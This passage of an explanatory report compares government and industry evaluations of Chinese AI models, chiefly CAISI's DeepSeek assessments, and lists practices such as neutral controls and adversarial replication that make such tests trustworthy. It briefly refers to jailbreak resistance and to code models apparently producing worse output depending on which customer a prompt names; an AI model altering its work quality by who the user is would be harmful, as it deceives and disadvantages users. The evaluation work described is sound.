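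CAISI's finding on cost was its most fragile. CAISI compared DeepSeek V3.1 with GPT-5-mini, a smaller American model, and found that GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI explained this choice of model and acknowledged its limits. The result was largely reversed seven months later, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported that the new DeepSeek model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The later finding did not help the administration's message, so it is good evidence that CAISI's staff were not simply producing the numbers that Lutnick wanted.

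The V4 evaluation also shows how two interested parties can disagree without either lying. V4 was roughly level with American models released two months earlier on DeepSeek's own benchmarks, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. It did nearly as well as the best American models in mathematics but much worse on CAISI's hacking and private programming tests. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Both steps make its estimate more believable than DeepSeek's.

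CAISI's 2025 measurements therefore support a warning about the DeepSeek models it tested, but not Lutnick's conclusion about "foreign AI", since every foreign model in the comparison came from one Chinese company.

### Signs that an assessment deserves trust

Four practices make it harder for people's interests to shape a test's result. Publishing the prompts and data lets others look for selective testing. Running American models through the same test shows whether a fault is specific to Chinese models. A neutral control shows whether a sensitive word changes the result or whether any added description would. The best check is for someone who wants the opposite answer to repeat the test.

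| Study | Published material | American models in the same test | Neutral control | Check by someone with the opposite interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | Results from public and private benchmarks | Four | None for political bias: the questions were about China | Partial |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Design and examples | Yes | A prompt naming no customer | None known |
| Booz Allen, 2026 | Technical appendix | One | Yes, but with poorly matched wording in some tests | None known |
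| Hirundo, 2026 | Altered model, and a task from a public benchmark | None reported | A football fan club, among others | None by 1 November |

Ticong reports that Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on a version of R1 that Huawei says resists jailbreaking better. This is a partial check on CAISI's findings, because Huawei has no wish to help Lutnick and would have had little reason to build a safer R1 if the original had been safe enough. However, Huawei did not repeat CAISI's tests.

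Of the three studies on code, Hirundo's has the best-matched comparison, but it didn't test an American model, so it supports a conclusion about Qwen3-Coder and not about Chinese models in general. It would also be the easiest to repeat. Alibaba could run the same benchmark task on its own model and on gpt-oss, hiding the customers' names from the graders. If Alibaba found the same gap in Qwen and none in gpt-oss, that result would be more convincing than another report from a company that sells a remedy.
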